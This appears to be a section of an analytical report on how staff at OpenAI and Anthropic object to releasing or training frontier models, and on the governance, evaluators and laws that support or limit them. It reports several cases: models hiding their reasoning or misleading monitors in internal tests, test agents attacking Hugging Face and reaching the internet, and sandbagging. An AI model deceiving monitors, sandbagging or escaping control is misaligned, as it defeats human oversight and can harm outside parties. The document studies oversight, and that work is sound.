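Engadget's *Fired OpenAI safety researchers dispute their dismissals in open letter* reported that the three asked OpenAI to keep its models monitorable and to honour its promise to bring in outside auditors. They feared that the company would use their dismissal as a pretext to pull back from outside oversight. NPR's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026) reported that OpenAI denied abandoning that promise. OpenAI signed METR and three other assessors the following month, so the worst of what they feared did not happen. But the company had said before then that it was already finalizing such contracts, so the letter may not have made the difference.

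OpenAI's research leaders said they agreed that the whole industry, including OpenAI, needed to make a commitment on monitoring. Managers at Texas City also agreed with the warnings they received but still postponed the repairs. OpenAI's agreement will matter more if the company gives up a design that would have made its models more capable.

### Objections to release and to training

On 24 November 2026, Axios reported that many OpenAI and Anthropic employees no longer believed their companies could safely release their most powerful unreleased models. *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026) draws on more than two dozen people familiar with the internal debates. Some thought researchers could solve the problem, while others wanted the companies to stop training new models.

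The sources said that the models had become difficult, and sometimes impossible, to control in internal tests. Some models reportedly hid their reasoning or wrote misleading explanations to satisfy the people monitoring them. One researcher argued that if models become smarter than people, they will be able to trick people, and many existing safety methods will stop working. Several employees said executives were out of touch with the danger, and some feared the executives would put profit first.

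More than two dozen sources is a lot for a leak, and neither company denied that the debate was taking place. But the sources are unnamed, some work outside the two companies, and worried people are more likely to talk to a reporter. The article therefore shows that there is serious disagreement, but not how many employees are worried. Outsiders also cannot examine the unreleased models to check how difficult they are to control.

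OpenAI replied that it had adopted new safety requirements that could slow its releases. Anthropic said it might slow down or hold back even at a cost, and that it had delayed the first stage of training for a recent model to improve security. Neither company attributed these measures to staff objections or announced a general halt to releases or training. OpenAI had begun offering a version of GPT-6.2 Sol in ChatGPT on 23 November, the day before the article appeared.

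Employees who oppose releasing a model and those who oppose training it are asking for different protections. If a company keeps a model to itself, the public cannot misuse it, but the model can still cause harm during testing or internal work. Unreleased models carried out the attack on Hugging Face. Anthropic's spokesperson likewise said that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe". Stopping training would prevent new hazards of this kind at that company, but it would cost much more, and a rival might continue training.

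Employees have also taken the dispute to the press. Greg Casar, a Democratic congressman from Texas, responded that Americans deserved to hear directly from the employees raising the alarm, according to IBTimes UK's *AI Staffers at Anthropic and OpenAI Reportedly Warn Unreleased Models Are Too*. Senator Brian Schatz of Hawaii said it was indefensible to wait until the following year to act.

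## Which of the conditions hold at AI developers

Employees who oppose training or releasing their companies' strongest models are asking managers to stop work that will otherwise continue. In other industries, such objections have succeeded mainly when a rule paused the work until someone answered them, or when a test could settle the argument. AI developers have written some rules like this for themselves, and lawmakers have added a few, but the chief executive usually still decides whether to proceed.

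### Who decides and who advises

The largest developers have published safety frameworks, which list abilities that would make a model dangerous and the safeguards it would then need. Anthropic published the first in 2023, and 11 other companies have followed, according to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*.

Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), a group of company leaders called the Safety Advisory Group reviews a model's test results and recommends whether to release it. The chief executive, or someone he designates, then decides. He can also decide without the group, which cannot "filibuster". OpenAI's leadership chooses the group's members and chair, and members serve one-year terms, so the leadership can soon replace an adviser who delays a popular product. NASA's technical authorities, by contrast, have the power to sign off and funding that projects do not control. The Future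 of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* recommends that OpenAI end its leaders' power to override the group.

Under the 2025 version of Anthropic's policy, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who is in charge of carrying out the policy, made the decisions. Anthropic rewrote the policy in February 2026, and Anthropic (2026) mentions no transfer of that power in its summaries of the changes. But the company has given more influence to its Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose members have no financial stake in the company and can choose a majority of its directors. Since April, the Trust has been able to request an outside review of Anthropic's risk reports, and it must approve the reviewers. The Trust can therefore examine a decision and eventually change the board's membership, but Anthropic has not announced any power for it to veto a release.

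| | OpenAI | Anthropic | Google DeepMind |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Who decides** | The chief executive or a person he designates | The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer (2025 text) | Internal governance bodies (2025 text) |
| **Who advises or reviews** | The Safety Advisory Group; a board committee can reverse the decision | The board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust | Safety teams that assess the model |
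| **How staff report breaches** | Through the company's Raising Concerns Policy | Through a separate policy on noncompliance and retaliation | Through Google's general channels; the framework has no procedure of its own |

Google DeepMind's framework offers an objector the least support, because it does not explain what happens when members of the deciding body disagree. Google does say it aims to inform governments if a model poses a serious public danger that the company has not dealt with.

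Under the 2025 version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy*, staff could report breaches anonymously, but the reports went to the Responsible Scaling Officer, one of the two people who had made the decision. In early 2026 Anthropic added further channels and a way to ask informally whether something was a breach. It has also reported breaches itself, disclosing in 2024 that it had finished one set of tests three days late and had left some basic techniques out of others.

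Tests also depend on the people who carry them out. The *Financial Times* reported that OpenAI had disbanded its Preparedness team, which assessed catastrophic risks, in July 2026. OpenAI says the team still exists (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI preparedness team*).

### What happens if nobody agrees

Under OpenAI's written policy, a model with "High" capabilities needs adequate safeguards before release. A model with "Critical" capabilities also needs them during development, and OpenAI is supposed to halt further development until it has specified those safeguards. The burden of proof is therefore on those who want to proceed, but the chief executive decides whether they have met it.

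OpenAI's Astra model was a test case for this rule. In 2025 the company had written that it expected to update the framework before any model became Critical. According to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026), OpenAI said on 18 August 2026 that Astra might already have reached that level in cybersecurity and that the company was still rewriting the framework. Ten days later it restarted its largest training run. On 1 September, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* confirmed the Critical rating and described the model's safeguards.

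Not For Private Gain (2026), a coalition that criticizes OpenAI's conversion into a more conventional company, argues that OpenAI was improvising these safeguards when it should have set the standard in advance. OpenAI can reply that it slowed its training in the meantime and specified safeguards before releasing Astra. Both points are fair. An employee who wanted a full halt until the new framework was ready could have cited the old one, but could not have enforced it. Lawrence Mulloy's launch constraint on the shuttle was similarly unenforceable, because he could waive it himself.

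OpenAI has since tightened its procedure and now requires one safety review before employees can use a research model and another before public release, according to its *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026). These reviews are a real sign-off if the reviewers can refuse approval, but OpenAI has not made clear who can, and it says its Safety Advisory Group "may" take part.

A stronger version would require a safety case, a structured argument with evidence that the risk is acceptable, like those nuclear operators prepare. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published in September, says that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any large run of reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and error. It calls full safety cases an "aspirational north star", so employees cannot yet insist on one.

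In 2023 Anthropic committed to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before a model reached the next danger level. Its current policy contains a weaker statement, that the company remains free to pause whenever it thinks this appropriate. Executives may in fact do so, but an employee who objects can no longer cite the 2023 commitment.

Companies can also easily revise their promises. Anthropic issued four versions of its policy between 24 February and 26 May 2026. Most of the changes after the first were small, and some strengthened oversight. Still, employees who want to hold a company to a commitment need to know that it will not change the text while they are disputing it.

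### Reaching the board

The Safety and Security Committee of OpenAI's nonprofit board can halt a release, which makes it a potentially powerful ally for dissenting staff. Its chair, Zico Kolter, testified during Elon Musk's lawsuit against Altman that the committee had formally requested a delay twice. He added that its requests for more data had delayed models many other times, and that nobody had resisted. His testimony is good evidence that the committee uses its power, but it is unclear whether an employee's objection prompted any of the delays.

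OpenAI's agreements with the attorneys general of California and Delaware require its directors to consider only the company's mission, not shareholders' profits, when they make decisions about safety. A manager can still tell an employee that a delay would cost too much, but the directors are not supposed to reject a delay for that reason.

The committee's members work part-time, and Not For Private Gain found no public evidence that they have dedicated staff. In September 2026, Kolter was the only director of the nonprofit who was not also on the company's board. The agreements required a second such director within a year of the restructuring in October 2025.

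Directors also depend on what others tell them. On 27 June 2026, two weeks before the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI's incident responders linked suspicious activity by AI agents to a cybersecurity test but advised that stopping the test "was not required". The agents crashed an internal server on 4 July, and OpenAI resumed testing on 7 July after a repair. Nobody has said publicly whether the committee heard about any of this before the attack. Similarly, *Challenger*'s launch director could have stopped the launch but did not know of Thiokol's objection.

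OpenAI's Preparedness Framework lets employees request a summary of a model's test results and of the Safety Advisory Group's recommendation, though OpenAI may withhold highly sensitive details. If an executive had overruled the group, employees could find out this way and take the matter to the board.

### No settled test

AI researchers can't test whether a model is safe as simply as Thiokol's engineers could test a rubber ring, by chilling it and timing how long it took to spring back. Anthropic acknowledged in February 2026 that it was becoming hard to rule out that its models had reached one of its danger levels for automated AI research, and that the judgement was more subjective than it wanted. It decided to write a sabotage risk report for every future model clearly more capable than Claude Opus 4.5.

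The wording of the levels is also open to dispute. OpenAI's definition of a Critical cyber capability includes finding and exploiting unknown flaws in "many hardened real-world critical systems" without human help. After the July attack, Tyler Johnson, founder of the watchdog group the Midas Project, thought that "a plain reading" showed OpenAI's models had met this definition. Fortune's *AI safety experts say OpenAI's rogue models may mean the company has* (2026) reports that OpenAI did not answer specific questions about it.

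A clean test result is also weaker evidence than it looks. As an invented example, suppose researchers run a model 300 times and it never tries to escape. If the true chance of an attempt were 1% per run, they would still see no attempts about 5% of the time (0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 0.05). So the test barely rules out a 1% rate, and at that rate a company running the model a million times a day would face 10,000 attempts daily.

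Even this calculation assumes that the model behaves the same in tests as in normal use. Unlike rubber, an AI model may detect a test and act differently. OpenAI lists this problem, known as sandbagging, among those it is still researching.

Developers can cope with uncertainty by agreeing in advance who gets the benefit of the doubt. In its *Frontier Governance Framework*, published in 2026 to comply with Californian and European law, OpenAI reports that it has sometimes treated a model as dangerous because it could not rule the danger out. This puts the burden of proof on those who think the model is safe, as an objector would want. But OpenAI describes most of its danger levels for losing control of a model as "exploratory", and many worried employees care about those levels.

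Altman and Brockman have proposed industry-wide limits on model capability. The first limit would depend on whether people can still monitor the model, and the proposal relies partly on perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text. InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026), which draws on TechCrunch, notes that OpenAI calculates its perplexity figures from internal code, so outsiders cannot check them. OpenAI's chief scientist also accepts that the figures are hard to compare between companies and miss some improvements in reasoning. Perplexity might be used to trigger more testing, but it does not show whether a model will follow its instructions.

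### Outside bodies and embedded evaluators

No American agency has to approve a new AI model before its release, so a concerned employee can't write to a regulator who, like Frances Kelsey at the FDA, could withhold approval. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish a safety framework and follow it. The state can seek up to $1 million for each violation, which is small for companies of this size. The European Commission has a stronger power under the EU's AI Act. It can restrict or recall a model, but it acts after the model has reached the market.

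Courts are another route, but a slow one. California sued OpenAI in November 2026, and its attorney general described the Hugging Face attack as one of 80 incidents showing a "loss of control", according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. OpenAI wrote in *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* that it wants public institutions to test models before release. Whether that would help objectors depends on whether those institutions could block a release or only publish results.

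For now, the companies choose which outside evaluators to invite in. Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that METR was getting access similar to an employee's. CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* reports that six METR staff have company hardware, office space and roughly the same internal access as Anthropic's own risk assessors. They cannot see customer data, legally privileged material or the design of the models. Anthropic cannot veto what they publish, but it can require narrow redactions, which METR may dispute in public.

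The arrangement gives Anthropic's employees someone at METR to talk to. The company encourages them to share information with METR as they would with colleagues who work on AI risk, according to UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access*. Anthropic's other evaluators have much less freedom. SecureBio, which is reviewing the chemical and biological weapons part of a risk report, needs permission to publish.

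OpenAI's four assessors are more restricted than METR is at Anthropic. If an employee who is not on an approved list contacts Apollo Research, Apollo must involve OpenAI before discussing anything of substance with the employee, according to Head Topics' *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). None of the assessors can read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. Apollo cannot publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently, but Apollo can report that OpenAI declined to confirm something.

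Mowshowitz notes that none of the four assessors is checking whether OpenAI keeps its own safety commitments, the check its dissenting staff would most like. OpenAI answers that no standards for such assessments exist yet and that it expects to expand the assessments. The assessors may well find technical problems, but an employee who fears retaliation gains little from talking to an outsider who has to tell the employer about the conversation.

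Neither company's evaluators can stop a release or a training run. They can make a danger harder to ignore or conceal, which was also the Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board's role at Hanford.

### What the law protects

SB 53 forbids AI developers from retaliating against certain employees for reporting a violation of the law, or a specific and substantial danger to the public from a catastrophic risk. The law defines such a risk as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. Large developers must also provide an anonymous reporting channel, send monthly updates to anyone who uses it, and share the reports with directors at least every quarter.

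New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, has no comparable protection for whistleblowers, so employees there rely on the state's general labour law. In the European Union, the whistleblower directive has applied to breaches of the AI Act since August 2026. In May 2025, Senator Chuck Grassley introduced the AI Whistleblower Protection Act, which would set a national rule in the United States. Congress does not appear to have passed it, and it will lapse unless it passes before the session ends in January 2027.

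| Law | Who can use it | Does it cover lawful but dangerous conduct? |
|---|---|---|
| **California's SB 53** | Employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents | Yes, if the danger is specific, substantial and catastrophic |
| **New York's labour law** | Current and former employees, and some contractors | Yes, if the danger to public health or safety is substantial and specific |
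| **EU whistleblower directive** | Employees, contractors, former staff and others who learn of a breach through work | Only if the conduct defeats the purpose of the rules |
| **AI Whistleblower Protection Act (bill)** | Current and former employees, and contractors | Yes, if the company fails to respond properly to a substantial and specific danger |

These laws have large gaps. SB 53 does not protect an engineer in California who works on products rather than risk, although the state's general law protects any employee who reports a suspected crime or breach of regulations. SB 53 covers reports to the authorities, a superior or a colleague with power to investigate, but not conversations with journalists or an outside group such as METR. The EU directive allows public disclosure in some circumstances, but probably does little for researchers employed in San Francisco.

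The requirement to show a specific danger is another problem. Mikita Balesni's proposal concerned models whose reasoning people cannot read. No law bans such models, and he would have had to show that a particular one posed a catastrophic danger. But his worry was that the design would make danger harder to detect.

SB 53 turns some safety commitments into legal duties. A large developer must follow the framework it publishes under the law, so an employee who reports a breach of that framework is reporting a violation of the law. But OpenAI has designated its Frontier Governance Framework for this purpose, not its Preparedness Framework. The Frontier Governance Framework applies to smaller disasters than the Preparedness Framework does, but it leaves out the promise to halt development at the Critical level. It also mostly covers models that OpenAI has released, and says only that the company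 "may" consult outside experts. Staff therefore have less legal support when they try to enforce OpenAI's strictest promises.

Contracts can also keep employees from speaking out. Until May 2024, OpenAI asked departing employees to sign agreements not to criticize it, and those who refused risked losing shares they had already earned. OpenAI dropped the terms after journalists exposed them, and published its Raising Concerns Policy that October. Also that month, Anthropic promised not to use such agreements to discourage people from raising safety concerns publicly. Confidentiality rules remain, and they matter more than a ban on criticism when an objector must reveal technical details to be convincing.

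Even a law with no gaps would leave the decision itself with the company, as David Lochridge found at OceanGate.

### The cost of delay, and of losing staff

Delays at AI developers have so far been short. OpenAI paused part of its training for two weeks in the summer, and IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情* reports that it stopped training and testing its strongest models for 11 days after an agent got onto the internet in September. Anthropic delayed the first stage of training for new models by six weeks. OpenAI's new monitoring adds about 20% to the computing needed for its most capable training runs, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*.

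OpenAI said that its pause had a competitive cost, and that it had to make such choices without knowing whether other developers followed comparable standards. Thiokol's engineers did not have to answer this argument, because no rival was going to launch *Challenger* if NASA waited. It changes the rule for when a delay is worthwhile. Let *r* be the chance that a rival causes the same harm anyway. Delay is then the better choice only when

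(1 − *r*) × *p* × *L* > *C*.

The invented company described at the start faces a 4.3% chance of disaster, with a loss 100 times the cost of delay. Delay remains worthwhile for it unless *r*, the chance that a rival would cause the same harm, exceeds about 77%. An even chance would therefore weaken the case for waiting but not defeat it. The argument about rivals also doesn't apply to an accident inside the company's own tests, such as the attack on Hugging Face, because a rival's accident would add to that harm rather than replace it.

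OpenAI's Preparedness Framework includes a version of the argument. If another developer releases a dangerous model without comparable safeguards, the framework allows OpenAI to lower its own. OpenAI must first judge that this would not meaningfully increase the overall risk, say publicly what it is doing, and remain more protective than the other developer. An objector could use these conditions to contest the decision, but OpenAI would judge whether it had met them.

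OpenAI is reportedly planning to sell shares to the public in 2027 or sooner, which adds to the pressure because employees who own shares would lose money if a delay lowered the price. A listing would also bring the company under the federal law that protects employees who report securities fraud, which could protect staff who report that the company misled investors about safety.

Rival companies compete to hire AI researchers, an advantage few refinery workers had. Executives at both companies also say they share the worry. Altman and Brockman published their proposed limits hours after Dario Amodei presented his own proposals for laws on the pace of development. An employee can quote these statements in an argument, and public attention since July has made it more embarrassing for managers to ignore them. But nobody has adopted a shared standard, so executives can support one without changing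 what their companies do.

Scarce skills protect a large group of employees much better than one person. OpenAI could not have replaced the hundreds who threatened to leave in 2023, but it dismissed three safety researchers in 2026 and kept releasing models. This protection may also shrink, because developers increasingly use AI to build new models. If AI takes over more of the research, the companies will need fewer of the people who now have the knowledge to object.
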